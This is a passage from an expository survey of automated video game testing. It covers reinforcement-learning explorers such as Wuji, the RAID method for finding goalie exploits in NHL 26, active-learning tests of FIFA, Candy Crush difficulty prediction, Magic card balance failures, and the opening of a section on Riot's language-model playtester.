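Wuji searches with a population of agents that learn by reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm selects among them and makes altered copies of the best, judged by progress through the game and the number of new states reached. Suppose agent A completes eight stages and reaches 200 states, B completes three stages and reaches 900 states, and C completes two stages and reaches 700 states. B is better than C on both measures, so the algorithm can drop C. It keeps both A and B because neither beats the other on both measures.

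This avoids having to decide how many new states are worth one completed stage.

Zheng and colleagues evaluated Wuji on a small game called Block Maze and on two commercial combat games, and reported that it was effective at both exploring and detecting bugs. In the commercial games it found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed. The confirmation doesn't show how serious the bugs were or whether players had encountered them. Three is a small number, but these games already had professional testing. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues, 2022) reports that 30 people were testing one of them.

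In the survey by Politowski and colleagues, one developer objected to tools tested on known bugs. The three discoveries partly address that objection. Wuji has since become a standard point of comparison for newer systems, including TITAN.

### Choosing where to look next

In *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing*, Celemin (2025) proposes a way to reduce retraining when a game changes. A trained network controls the agent's movement, and a separate program selects its destination. If the designers change how high the player can jump, only the network needs retraining.

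Celemin, who works at the game company Tencent, gives another reason for the division. A bug in the level can corrupt what an agent sees or make the results of its actions inconsistent. During a test this affects the agent only briefly, but during training it can damage everything the agent learns. This is awkward for methods such as EA's, in which the agents test while they train. Celemin first trains the network in a controlled level.

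To choose a destination, the program divides the level into a grid and estimates two things for each cell. One is f, the quantity under test, such as how often agents have visited the area. The other is c, its confidence in that estimate, which is close to 1 near places that agents have visited and close to 0 far from them. It then sends the agent to the cell with the lowest value of

a = f − (1 − c)σ

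where σ sets how strongly the search favors the unknown. If σ is 1, a busy corridor with f = 0.9 and c = 0.95 scores 0.85, while a neglected corner with f = 0.1 and c = 0.2 scores −0.7, so the agent goes to the corner. The same formula can search for performance problems if f is the frame rate, the number of images the game draws per second. The program will then favor areas where the game is slow as well as areas it knows little about.

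The program also controls how the agent moves on the way. The agent follows its trained network with probability c and otherwise acts at random. It travels efficiently in familiar areas and bumps into things in unfamiliar ones.

Celemin repeated each hour-long test 20 times. The full system covered 2.52 times as much of the map as agents that were sent to random destinations and took no random actions. Most of this gain came from choosing destinations by the formula, since the figure was still 2.43 without random actions. Taking random actions at a constant rate lowered it to 1.81.

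Celemin also simulated a "ghost wall", which looked solid but let the player through. The map of walkable ground marked it as an obstacle, so a well-trained agent would normally go around it. The full system went through the wall many more times than the version without random actions, although both covered almost the same amount of the level.

Celemin concludes that the system finds bugs more often, but the evidence comes from one simulated wall, with no count of other bugs. The levels were adapted for the study, and Celemin was still working to bring the system into a large commercial production. The system may also miss some of the worst collision faults, which let players into places that make no physical sense, because it can use the designers' map of walkable ground to discard such places as destinations. Gordillo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents no such map.

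Other recent work has also raised coverage. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, found that several curious agents working together covered more of a 3D game than one agent, by three measures, and in less time. *Synergizing Code Coverage and Gameplay Intent* (2025) describes a system that concentrates on code that programmers have just changed, where new bugs are most likely. In versions of *Overcooked* and *Minecraft*, it ran over 94% of the branches in that code (the alternative paths a program can take at a decision), nearly double the share for ordinary reinforcement learning, while completing 98% of its tasks. The main results of both studies are about coverage and efficiency, not faults.

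### Whether more coverage finds more bugs

*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (2022) ran several learning methods on a version of Block Maze with 400 possible states. The methods that reached more states also detected more bugs, so exploring more seems to help find bugs. Code coverage was a poor guide by comparison, because the agents ran about 96% of the code without reaching all the states, and none of them got to the goal.

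However, the maze almost guarantees this result. *Harnessing Pre-trained Generalist Agents for Software Engineering Tasks* (2023), which used the same game, explains that the game's bugs sit at particular locations and have no direct effect on play. The agent finds a bug by going to the right place, so counting bugs is much the same as measuring coverage at a sample of locations. Real faults often depend on what the player does at a location, or on what happened earlier.

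Tufano and colleagues gave agents points for playing well and extra points for finding parts of a game where the frame rate drops. In *CartPole*, a simple game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, they simulated two performance bugs by marking two short stretches of the track. The median agent trained this way found at least one bug in 984 of 1,000 games, compared with 706 for agents trained only to play. Agents that acted at random rarely found either.

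The comparison favors the first group, because those agents had earned 50 points during training each time they reached one of the same two stretches, and so had learned where these particular bugs were. Tufano and colleagues treat the test as a proof of concept. They then used the method in *SuperTuxKart*, an open-source 3D racing game, where it found areas with unusually low frame rates that nobody had planted.

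The best evidence on coverage comes from the team that included NetEase developers. They took 76 real bugs that had been fixed, according to the records of five commercial games, and put them back into versions of those games or open versions of parts of them. Five kinds of agent then searched each game in five runs of 12 hours. One acted at random, three used reinforcement learning and the last was Wuji.

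Two of the learning agents differed only in a curiosity reward, which raised average state coverage from 42% to 52% and the share of bugs found from 17% to 23%. Wuji reached 50% of the states and found 23% of the bugs, while the random agent reached 43% and found 15%. All the agents faced the same division of each game into states, so the comparison is fair.

The team also used Kendall's τ to measure how well the ranking by coverage matched the ranking by bugs found. This measure compares results two at a time. If the result with higher coverage always has more bugs, τ is 1, and if it always has fewer, τ is −1. In Sestini and colleagues' four results, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In four of the NetEase games, τ for state coverage was between 0.65 and 0.83. In the fifth, a tower-defense game, it was only 0.2. Wuji had the lowest state coverage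 in that game, at 31%, but found more bugs than the random agent, which covered 39%.

Code coverage was less informative in most of the games. The five agents ran much the same code, and their coverage often stopped rising in under half an hour, because a few basic actions use most of a game's core code. In a tank game, for example, an agent that fires one shot has run most of the code for bullets, but the code for starting the next round runs only if somebody wins.

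Agents that covered more states therefore tended to find more bugs, but even the best agents missed more than three-quarters of the bugs on average, and all five missed 36 of the 76. One of those 36 was in the tank game, where a skill that repairs friendly tanks also repaired any enemy within range. Tanks that got that close to an enemy were usually destroyed before they could use the skill. More time would probably not have helped the agents much, because results had settled after 12 hours.

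Some bugs turned up only because an agent played badly. In the tower-defense game, the trained agents received a reward for building a tower and a penalty for destroying one, so they had little reason to demolish their towers, but the random agent sometimes did. With every tower gone, the displayed attack strength should have dropped to zero, but it still showed 10.

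## Finding ways to beat the goalkeeper in NHL 26

Most of the agents described so far searched levels for holes, traps and crashes. Sports games can have another kind of weakness, such as a computer-controlled goalkeeper that works exactly as programmed but lets in almost every shot from one spot. Players who discover that spot will keep shooting from it. To find it before they do, a testing agent has to play against the goalkeeper and score.

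Testing the goalkeeper is probably the kind of game testing closest to testing an AI agent, because the goalkeeper is a player that observes a situation and chooses what to do. Unlike a wall, which either stops the player or doesn't, a goalkeeper responds to what the attacker has just done, so the tester has to search through different ways of attacking as well as different positions.

### Easy goals in FIFA 99

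*Software Testing by Active Learning for Commercial Games* (Xiao, Southey and colleagues, 2005) describes testing EA's FIFA soccer game with active learning, in which a program uses its results so far to choose what to try next. *Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis by Machine Learning* (Southey, Xiao and colleagues, 2005) explains the steps. The tool first tries random situations and records whether each leads to a goal. A learning program then summarizes the results as rules, each marking out an area where goals are likely or unlikely. The tool runs more trials just inside and just outside the edges of these areas and learns the rules again, repeating this until the rules stop changing or time runs out.

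The simplest test was the corner kick in *FIFA 99*. The players start in fixed positions, so the two coordinates of the ball's landing place are enough to describe a trial. Because the game includes some chance, the tool repeated each kick ten times and counted a landing place as easy if more than four of the kicks produced a goal. In *Applying Machine Learning and Selective Sampling Techniques to Game Software Testing* (Xiao, 2007), the tool started with 100 landing places and added 30 in each round. After 100 rounds it had tried 3,100 places, which took 31,000 kicks.

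The rules showed a large area around the right-hand goalpost where a corner kick had more than a 40% chance of producing a goal. The team replayed some of those kicks and saw a nearby defender running away from the ball instead of intercepting it. According to Xiao, many players were already scoring easily from corner kicks, a weakness that the original testing had not removed.

Another test put a lone attacker against the goalkeeper. The attacker dribbled in one direction, then turned and dribbled in another. One rule described an attacker who starts to the right of the goal, runs across the front of it and then cuts sharply towards it. In replays, the goalkeeper came out to challenge, gave up and ran back. An attacker who turned towards the goal at that moment had a good chance to score.

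That rule fit 29 of the 30 trials it was based on, but none of those trials included a shot. To save time, the program judged each chance using rules it had learned from an earlier test of shots at the goalkeeper. Xiao warns that mistakes in the earlier rules carry over to later ones and may grow.

It's also unclear how much the active learning helped. Random trials did well on corner kicks. In the dribbling test, where seven numbers describe each trial, the active learning methods did no better overall than random choice. They had a clearer advantage on artificial problems with eight or ten numbers. Xiao suggests that the dribbling test may have been too complicated for the number of trials.

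In *Evolutionary behavior testing of commercial computer games*, Chan, Denzinger and colleagues at the University of Calgary had already searched the same game for whole sequences of button presses that lead from the kickoff to a goal. They used an evolutionary algorithm, as Zheng and colleagues later did for Wuji, to improve on sequences that scored or came close. They flagged sequences that scored in all ten trials, but some of these failed to score when the team watched them at normal speed. The game's random number generator turned out to be less random when the program called it many times in quick succession. The team then ran each flagged sequence 100 times, with short delays, and kept the roughly 100 sequences that scored at least 80 times.

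The game's designers considered many of these ways to score realistic soccer and hard enough to repeat, but others needed fixing. In one, an attacker kicks the ball towards the goal line and a defender slows down, expecting it to go out. The attacker reaches the ball just in time and passes to a teammate, who scores. This needed fixing because the defender makes the same mistake nearly every time.

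Xiao objected that people may struggle to reproduce such long sequences and that game companies prefer a general description of the weakness. Southey and colleagues ignored very small areas for a similar reason. If a corner kick scored only when the ball landed on one exact pixel, players could hardly hit that pixel on purpose, so the weakness would matter less as an exploit.

Southey, Holte and colleagues (2005) report in *Machine Learning for Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis* that they connected the tool to *FIFA 2004* with only minor changes, and that EA actively used it to develop and test the series. This is better evidence of practical value than most research tools have, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses the tool helped remove before release.

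### Making each new agent find a different shot

In EA's ice hockey series, too, human testers play against the goalie (goalkeeper) to look for exploits, and they have to test again whenever the game or the goalie's behavior changes. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to look for exploits in a development version of *NHL 26*. They call their method RAID, after the initials of their paper's title, *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*.

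The test has only one attacker and one goalie on the ice. The attacker starts near the center line and has the controls a human player would use: one control stick for skating, another for the hockey stick, and five buttons for feints that draw the goalie out of position. It can act only on every fifth frame, and the system smooths its stick movements. These limits make the agent less likely to win through reactions no person could match, which addresses part of Xiao's objection to the Calgary sequences.

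The agent earns rewards for scoring goals, moving the puck closer to the net, and taking shots that the game's own formula rates as promising. An untrained agent would rarely score, so it would have little to learn from if only goals were rewarded. Training stops when the agent scores on 90% of its attempts or goes 50,000 training steps without improving.

Fuchs and colleagues first ran this ordinary training 20 times, each with a different random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. Each run took between 16 and 152 minutes. Nine agents learned a snapshot, a quick shot with little windup, from the left side of the goal. The other 11 learned a backhand shot from the right. No agent settled on a third way to score, because nothing rewarded finding one.

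To get further, developers would have to repair the goalie against both shots and train again. If they considered the shots fair, they would have to change the reward so that the agents ignored them. RAID makes that change automatically, in five steps:

1. Start with a list of strategies that no longer earn a reward. The list can be empty, or testers can fill in strategies they already know about.
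2. Set the reward for the coming round. A strategy z earns its normal reward unless it is similar to one on the list, in which case it earns 0.
3. Create a new, untrained agent and train it with this reward until it stops improving.
4. Let the best version of the agent play until it has scored 100 goals. Record its most common shot type and the average position of its shots.
5. If the agent scores on at least 10% of its attempts, add this record to the list. Then return to step 2 for the next round.

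Two strategies are similar if they use the same type of shot from positions within 2 meters of each other. In symbols, z is new if every strategy z′ on the list satisfies

type(z) ≠ type(z′) or distance(z, z′) > 2 m

Suppose the list contains a backhand shot from 3 meters directly in front of the net. A backhand from 4 meters on the same line would earn nothing, because the two positions are only 1 meter apart. A backhand from 6 meters would earn the full reward, and so would a snap shot from the original position.

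The 2-meter limit came from discussions with the game's developers. A tester who wants fewer, more varied results can raise it to 4 meters without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. But the rule depends only on how an attack ends. If two attacks fool the goalie differently and finish with the same shot from the same place, RAID treats them as one strategy and stops rewarding both.

Different shots often required different approaches. In one experiment, the agents from rounds 12 and 13 shot from almost the same place but skated there from opposite sides, one to take a backhand and the other a snapshot.

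### What the agents found

The team ran RAID with two seeds on a single desktop computer.

| Search | Training runs | Time | Different strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 20 | 16 to 152 minutes per run | 2 |
| RAID, shorter experiment | 10 | 14 hours | 10 |
| RAID, longer experiment | 30 | 48 hours | 19 |

RAID's runs averaged about an hour and a half, within the range for ordinary training, so the extra variety didn't come from much longer runs. Within their first ten rounds, both experiments found the snapshot and the backhand seen in the ordinary runs, along with eight other strategies.

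New strategies became harder to find. In the longer experiment, each of the first ten rounds produced a strategy that scored on more than 10% of attempts, but only three of the last eleven did. Good strategies may still remain after a failed round, because the agent may have become stuck on a poor version of a good idea. RAID therefore leaves weak strategies off the list so that later agents can try them again.

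Fuchs and colleagues showed the development team the strategies from their first RAID run, and six matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an outdated version of the game that still contained these exploits, and the agents found them without being given a description.

This shows that RAID can find weaknesses that professional testers consider real. It doesn't show what share it finds, because Fuchs and colleagues don't say how many exploits the testers had found in total. Six would be an excellent result out of 7, but a poor one out of 40. They also don't report RAID finding any exploit that the testers had missed. The comparison with "hours-long" human sessions doesn't prove that RAID is faster, since its experiments also took many hours. Its advantage is that nobody has to watch it run before the list is ready.

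A person still has to review that list, because the reward measures only how well a strategy scores. Attackers are supposed to score sometimes, and a shot that beats the goalie on half of all attempts could be an exploit or a fair result for a difficult move. The test also had no defenders, so a strategy that needs several seconds of undisturbed skating might rarely work in a full match. The reviewer has only 10 or 19 strategies to consider, rather than a recording of everything the agents did.

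Testers can reduce this work by adding intended shots and known exploits the studio hasn't fixed to the list before the first round. But this could also hide a fault. If the designers approve a certain wrist shot, RAID will ignore any other wrist shot taken within 2 meters of it, including one that works because the goalie has frozen.

Some agents surprised the team by scoring without taking a shot. The rule for recording strategies was meant only to describe what the agents did, but it applied only when an agent shot the puck, so these goals were left off the list. For goals without a shot, Fuchs and colleagues now use the puck's last position before the goal. They take the omission as further evidence that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them.

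Using an average position causes another problem. One agent learned to shoot from two different places, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots were more than 2 meters from the average. Later agents could still earn a reward for copying those shots. In a more extreme case, if an agent divided its shots equally between two places 5 meters apart, the average would be 2.5 meters from each, at a point where the agent never shoots. RAID would block the area around that point and keep rewarding both real strategies. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters before recording them.

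Players encountered some weak goaltending in the finished game. EA's October 20 update notes for *NHL 26* (2025) list a fix for goalies sometimes failing to drop into a low blocking stance, for example when the puck was moving slowly. On December 1, EA improved goalies' reactions to shots from sharp angles. EA doesn't connect either change with RAID or the six exploits, and one or both may have been general improvements.

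### Quality diversity

RAID is a simple example of quality diversity, an approach meant to find many different solutions that all work well. Ordinary training is meant to find a single best solution, and novelty rewards don't measure how well a solution works. A tester looking for ways to beat a goalie needs both variety and a high scoring rate.

MAP-Elites, which Fuchs and colleagues cite, is one of the best-known methods in the field. It divides the possible solutions into boxes and keeps the best one found in each. For hockey, each box might represent one type of shot from one part of the ice. The program makes altered copies of the strategies it has kept and tests them. Suppose a copy belongs in the box for backhands from the left and scores on 40% of attempts. If the strategy already in that box scores on 30%, the copy replaces it. But the copy can't replace a wrist shot from the right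 that scores on only 15%, because that strategy is in a different box.

Because strategies compete only within their own box, a mediocre one can survive long enough for later copies to improve it. Without the boxes, the two most effective shots would soon crowd out everything else, much as they did in the 20 ordinary training runs. RAID trains agents one after another and, instead of using permanent boxes, blocks an area around each successful strategy, so an agent never has to compete with the strategies that earlier agents found.

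Other methods train several reinforcement-learning agents at once and give them a bonus for behaving differently. DOMiNO, one such method, learns how to compare behaviors while the agents are still learning. Fuchs and colleagues cite later research that found this unstable and unable to produce varied behavior in complex settings. RAID keeps the list fixed while each agent trains, which makes the task more stable, but the total time grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies the tester wants.

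All of these methods depend on what counts as a different strategy. Shot type and position make sense for hockey, and a tester can check them on a video. A weakness that depends on something else, such as how tired the goalie is, might never appear as a separate strategy. Fuchs and colleagues leave open how to measure differences in multiplayer games or between agents that act by writing text. This question also matters when researchers apply diversity search to language models.

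### Checking that an exploit is gone

Fuchs and colleagues warn against relying on a second RAID run to check whether a change to the goalie has stopped one of the six exploits. The exploit could be missing from that run by luck, because their two seeds produced different sets of strategies even though the game had not changed. In each experiment, the eighth round found a strategy that the other experiment never found.

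Repeating the search after a repair makes it less likely that a remaining exploit will be missed, but it takes time. If RAID has a 70% chance of finding a particular exploit when it is present, one run will miss it 30% of the time after a failed repair, and three runs will all miss it 2.7% of the time. At 14 hours each, three runs would take 42 hours. Two experiments are too few to show whether 70% is the right figure for any particular exploit.

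Testers also can't rely on the old agent to check the new goalie, because a slight change in the game can make a trained agent stop scoring, even though a person could adjust the timing a little and score as easily as before. Fuchs and colleagues therefore leave this check to human testers, who watch what the agent did and try to do the same in the repaired game.

Testers could also check a repair by reversing RAID's reward rule, though Fuchs and colleagues don't discuss this. A new agent would earn a reward only for the suspect type of shot from within 2 meters of the original position, so it would spend its whole training looking for a way around the repair. If the agent failed, that would still not prove that the exploit was gone, but it would be stronger evidence than a general search that didn't find it.

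Southey and colleagues proposed regression tests for *FIFA* that reuse one fixed set of trials. This suits corner kicks because the program can aim the ball at exactly the same places every time. If a repair makes the defender clear the ball, the scoring rate in the old weak area will fall. But the repair may also draw the defender away from another part of the field and create a new weak area. The fixed trials will miss it unless some of them land there.

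Repairs can cause similar trouble for a goalkeeper that has learned its behavior. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a goalkeeper's positioning for *EA Sports FC 25*, a later game in EA's soccer line. Experts then identified three situations in which it played badly. The team trained it further on each one in turn, mixing in earlier experience so that it would keep its existing skills. After every repair, they tested it again on all three situations and on the last set of situations from its main training. The table shows how often it succeeded.

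| Situation | Before repairs | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last stage of main training | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Weak situation 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Weak situation 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Weak situation 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

Each repair improved the goalkeeper in the situation it targeted, though the third situation is so hard that Sestini and colleagues consider a 14% success rate close to the most anyone could expect. But the first repair almost eliminated the goalkeeper's few successes in the second situation, and the third repair lowered its success rate there by 11 percentage points. A team that retested only the situation it had just targeted would have missed both declines. Developers of AI models also correct unwanted behavior with further training, so they have the same reason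 to repeat their old tests.

The goalkeeper shipped in *EA Sports FC 26*, and EA (2026) reports that its developers check it against more than 300 fixed scenarios. Such scenarios can be a poor measure of how well a goalkeeper plays. In the study by Sestini and colleagues, the learned goalkeeper passed 91.5% of tests written by experts, compared with 94% for the game's older, hand-written goalkeeper. When an experienced human player then played 400 games against each, the learned goalkeeper saved 54% of the shots and the older one saved 48%.

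## Testing difficulty and balance in Candy Crush and card games

A goalkeeper that saves 54% of shots may or may not be too good, depending on who is shooting and what the designers wanted. A tester looking for balance problems therefore needs separate results for players of different skill levels, because an average over all of them can hide a problem.

### How an even win rate can hide a fault

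Suppose a new deck in a two-player card game won half of its first 1,000 games. Skilled players played 200 of those games and won 140, or 70%. Everyone else played 800 and won 360, or 45%. A test that flags only decks with an average win rate above 55% would not flag this one.

The 70% win rate doesn't prove that the deck is too strong, because skilled players win more often with almost any deck, especially against weaker opponents. Testers would need to know how the same players do with other decks against equally skilled opponents. If the players normally win half of those games but win 70% with the new deck, the deck is the likely cause.

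This kind of fault can grow without any change to the game. If skilled players come to play 60% of the deck's games, its average win rate will rise from 50% to 60%, unless opponents learn to counter it. The fault can also be hard to detect early on. If skilled players had played only 20 of the first 1,000 games and won 14, the margin of error on their win rate would be about 20 percentage points either way, so the result could be luck.

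The choice of testing agent matters for the same reason. An agent that copies typical players would win a little under half its games with this deck, while one trained only to win might win 70% or more. The imitating agent helps predict how a game will play at release. An agent trained to win, like those that looked for ways past the *NHL 26* goalie, can show what players may discover later.

Even the difficulty of a one-player puzzle depends on how testers count. Anghileri (2018), in *Improving Automatic Playtesting through Gameplay Simulation with Player Modeling Techniques*, a thesis supervised partly at the game company King, measures it by the success rate

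sr = s/a

where s is the number of times a group of players completed the level and a is the number of times they tried. Suppose one player wins at the first attempt and another needs nine attempts. The success rate is 2/10, or 20%. Averaging the two players' own rates, 100% and 11%, would give 56%. King's measure gives more weight to people who get stuck, as long as they keep trying. Someone who gives up after one attempt hardly affects it.

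### Copying the moves of Candy Crush players

King makes *Candy Crush Saga*, in which the player swaps neighboring candies to line up three or more of the same color. In most levels, the player must reach a goal within a fixed number of moves. Matched candies disappear and random new ones replace them, so a good plan can still fail. Anghileri estimates that an average level has 32 moves with about ten possible swaps for each, which makes roughly 10^32 sequences before counting the random candies.

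An early testing agent for Candy Crush used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates how play might continue after each possible move and favors moves that turn out well. Anghileri describes two later agents that used neural networks. Purmonen trained a network to copy the tree search, and it predicted difficulty about as well in much less time. Eisen trained a similar network on the moves of real players, and its predictions had a lower average error than those of the tree search. Since Purmonen's network was only about as accurate as the tree search, the improvement seems to come from training on human moves.

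Gudmundsson and colleagues at King published this approach in *Human-Like Playtesting with Deep Learning* (2018). In slides from a talk, Asadi (2019) shows that the network receives the board as more than 100 layers of yes-or-no features and gives a probability for each of 144 actions, which is the number of pairs of neighboring squares on a nine-by-nine board (72 horizontal and 72 vertical).

In Anghileri's tests, a network trained on a random sample of players chose the player's actual move about half the time, compared with about 10% for a random pick from ten possible swaps. The player's move was among the network's top three choices in about 81% of cases. The network copies mistakes as well as good moves, so an accurate copy of weak players will play badly, as this kind of test requires.

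To test a new level, the agent plays it many times, and a formula fitted to older levels converts its success rate into a prediction for people. The agent doesn't have to play as well as people do, because the formula can correct for a consistent gap, such as winning half as often. But the formula can't convert a success rate of zero, so Anghileri gave every level the agent never won the same prediction, an average from the training levels. Designers would want to know whether such a level is merely hard or close to impossible, and this method can't show them.

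Outsiders can't easily judge how accurate the predictions are, because King treats its players' success rates as confidential and Anghileri published only rescaled values. *Playtesting Candycrush* (2022), a blog post about Gudmundsson and colleagues' paper, calls the paper "a bit vague on the actual numbers", although the paper does show that levels that were harder for the agent tended to be harder for people.

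The gain in speed is clearer. According to the paper's conclusion, quoted in the post, human playtesting took seven days for each set of 15 levels, while the agent could estimate a level's difficulty in less than a minute. At that speed, a designer can change and retest a level many times in one day. King had used the agent for more than a year on over 1,000 new levels and reported that its accuracy remained stable.

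The agent learns from what people have already played, so it has no data to learn from when King first adds a new feature, such as a blocker (an obstacle on the board). In PocketGamer.biz's *Crafting Candy Crush’s difficulty*, King product manager John Davies says that new levels usually mix long-established blockers with recent ones. Gudmundsson and colleagues write that it was easy to retrain the agent for new features. They also tried the method on an unreleased game with little playtest data, where the agent was useful but "much noisier". Anghileri left out levels with a time limit (4.73% of the game) and levels with a special candy that can move to any square (2.83%).

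### Different kinds of player

A network trained on all players' moves learns roughly an average style, so it can fail to flag a level that is easy for one group and frustrating for another. Anghileri divided 32,479 players into six groups by how their success rates changed over 2,500 levels, and trained a separate agent on each group.

| Success compared with other players | Share of players |
| --- | --- |
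| Consistently high | 2% |
| Rising | 8% |
| Falling | 11% |
| Near average, more variable | 22% |
| Near average, steadier | 30% |
| Consistently low | 28% |

The agents chose different moves about 30% of the time when given the same boards. But each predicted its own group's moves only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points better than the general agent did. Anghileri explains that every group still contained many different players, and the network averaged their habits.

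Small differences in single moves can add up over a level. Using the separate agents reduced the average error in predicted difficulty by 13%. An average error of 10 percentage points, for example, would fall to 8.7. The average squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, fell by about 23%. That is close to the drop expected if every error shrank by 13%, so the separate agents don't seem to have improved the worst predictions more than the others.

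Even the players in the weakest group had finished all 2,500 levels, so none of the six groups included people who had quit in frustration. Such quitting is the clearest sign that a level is too hard. An agent that copies only the players who stayed will probably underestimate how hard the game is for newcomers.

Anghileri also tried to separate skill from luck by having the agent replace a larger share of its moves with random ones in each successive test. The faster the success rate falls as random moves increase, the more strategy the level needs. Two levels with the same 30% success rate can need different amounts of strategy, and players may find losing to bad luck more annoying than losing through their own mistakes. Anghileri tested only 20 levels this way, all of which the agent could win without the random moves.

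Designers can also define the play styles themselves. Anghileri describes a study of the small game *MiniDungeons* that used five agents, each with its own style. One headed for the exit, one hurried there, one avoided damage, one fought every monster and one collected treasure. Luo and colleagues describe RIDGE, a single agent that shifted between four styles in the survival game *Crafter*. It reached both the crafting and the fighting parts of the game, but succeeded less often at each than an agent devoted to that style.

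Testers with invented play styles can show how hard a level is for a treasure hunter, but not how many treasure hunters will play it. If treasure hunters fail 80% of the time and everyone else fails 20%, the overall failure rate is 26% when one player in ten hunts treasure and 50% when half of them do. Luo and colleagues therefore warn against treating a varied set of testers as a model of the player population unless someone has compared the set with real people.

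Which people an agent copies also matters. *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer, 2019) used 427 recordings of human testers to train agents that look for bugs. Across three small games with 45 bugs, those agents were competitive with human testers. But the people in the recordings were trying to break the games, for example by walking into walls, so agents trained on them would be a poor guide to how hard ordinary players find a level.

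A studio without recordings of players can train an agent by reinforcement learning instead. Burelli, of the IT University of Copenhagen and Tactile Games, did this for the puzzle game *Lily's Garden*. The agent couldn't match people on every level, but fewer players completed the levels that took it more moves. The best predictor of completion rates was the number of moves in roughly the best 5% of the agent's runs. *Predicting Game Engagement and Difficulty Using AI Players* (Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that an agent's best performance could track human results more closely than its average performance.

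A likely reason is that an agent's bad runs partly reflect its own poor play. Suppose it averages 60 moves to finish each of two levels, but its best runs take 25 moves on the first and 45 on the second. Competent players will probably find the first level easier.

### Who decides that a level is too hard

King now runs its playtesting bot thousands of times on a level. According to mobilegamer.biz's *How King balances human and AI-powered design in Candy Crush Saga*, the designers then look at the results and decide whether players would get the intended experience. In software testing terms, the designers are the oracle. A thousand runs are enough to estimate the bot's success rate to within about three percentage points, but more runs won't correct its prediction of how players will do if the bot handles a new blocker incorrectly.

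King has also automated some of the adjustments. GamesIndustry.biz's *How King is using AI to speed up development* describes a program that alters a level and sends the best versions to the designers. This makes the bot's errors more important, because if the program tries 100 versions and keeps those whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target, it will keep some only because the bot misjudged them. The designers' review and checks of the predictions against players' results after release are both useful safeguards.

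People may disagree with the designers' target for a level's difficulty. Level 65 of *Candy Crush Saga*, originally meant to be the last in the game, came out too hard. In mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a ‘good’ Candy Crush Saga level*, King's Xavier Guardiola says that it has earned more money than any other level and has also caused the most players to quit. When King gave different versions of the level to different players, the harder versions led more people to pay in the short term. Someone watching that month's sales could therefore be pleased with a success rate that someone trying to keep players would want to change.

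### How Oko got past human testers

*Magic: The Gathering* is a card game in which players build their own decks, so the strength of a card depends on thousands of others. In 2019 its publisher, Wizards of the Coast, released the card Oko, Thief of Crowns, and within weeks banned it from Standard, a format limited to recent sets. In *Play Design Lessons Learned*, Hawley explains the failure on behalf of Play Design, the team responsible for card strength.

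Oko is a planeswalker, a type of card that stays in play and offers a choice of abilities every turn. It costs only three mana, the resource players spend on cards, so it can appear early in a game. One of its abilities turns an opponent's creature into an ordinary elk. Hawley writes that the team underestimated how many kinds of card this ability would make useless, including most that cost more than Oko.

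The team did a lot of playtesting, but it was still changing the design at the same time. Earlier versions of Oko relied mainly on a broader power to steal the opponent's cards, which opponents enjoyed even less than having their creatures turned into elk. While reworking Oko, the team was also trying different structures for the deck it belonged in and changing the costs of other planeswalkers. Hawley says that during "a slew of late redesigns" the team lost sight of how powerful the card had become. He offers no single cause and doesn't say how long anyone tested the final version.

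Each redesign made earlier results less relevant, and a small team can't replace them quickly. Suppose 12 testers each play ten games a day for ten days, which makes 600 games because each game needs two players. If a tenth of those games match an Oko deck against some other deck, the team has 60 results and a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, too wide to reliably distinguish a deck that wins 60% of its games from one that wins half. Such a team has to rely largely on judgment, and Hawley mainly describes errors of judgment.

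Agents could play far more games after each change. Google tried this in 2021 with *Chimera*, an experimental card game, using trained agents to play very large numbers of games so that it could compare designs. King's method of copying people would not have worked for Oko, because nobody outside the company had played with the card. Agents that learn by playing each other would not need records of human play, but they would have to learn to build decks as well as play them, and retrain after every redesign. Until they found the right deck for Oko, their results could make the card look fair.

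They would also have needed a target for how strong a card should be. Wizards had deliberately made its main sets stronger over the previous year, so a card that beat last year's cards was no cause for alarm. Hawley calls the strength of a format "such a nebulous concept" that the team doesn't try to define it rigorously. For later planeswalkers, he proposes asking what each one could push out of the game if it turned out to be strong. Testers could measure that by tracking which other cards stop appearing in winning decks.

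A card can become dominant even if nobody changes it. Wizards designed Field of the Dead to work with an older card, Scapeshift, and Hawley judges that its strength was about right while both were in Standard. Then Scapeshift left the format with the older sets, and Field of the Dead became dominant even without it. A regression test of the card's rules would still have passed, since the card worked as before. To catch the change, the team would have had to retest the balance with the remaining cards.

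## Language models as testers at Riot Games and elsewhere

King's agents needed records of earlier players, and agents that learn a card game by playing each other need a lot of practice. A language model can start from a written instruction such as "win the game". It could test a new quest on the day a designer finishes it, if it plays well enough to reach the faults and can recognize them.

The most complete account of a language-model tester comes from Riot Games, the studio behind *League of Legends*. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) describe Buddy, an agent they built from existing language models and existing software for running them. They did not train a model or give the agent a walkthrough.

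### How Buddy plays

Buddy plays Dogwood, a small single-player role-playing game that Timbre Games developed as a research sandbox. The player explores a 3D world, talks to characters, collects items and fights turn-based battles. A model may have learned from the many online guides to games such as *Minecraft* and *Pokémon*, but Dogwood is unpublished and, like a game still in development, has no such guides. However, a commercial role-playing game may be many times larger than Dogwood.

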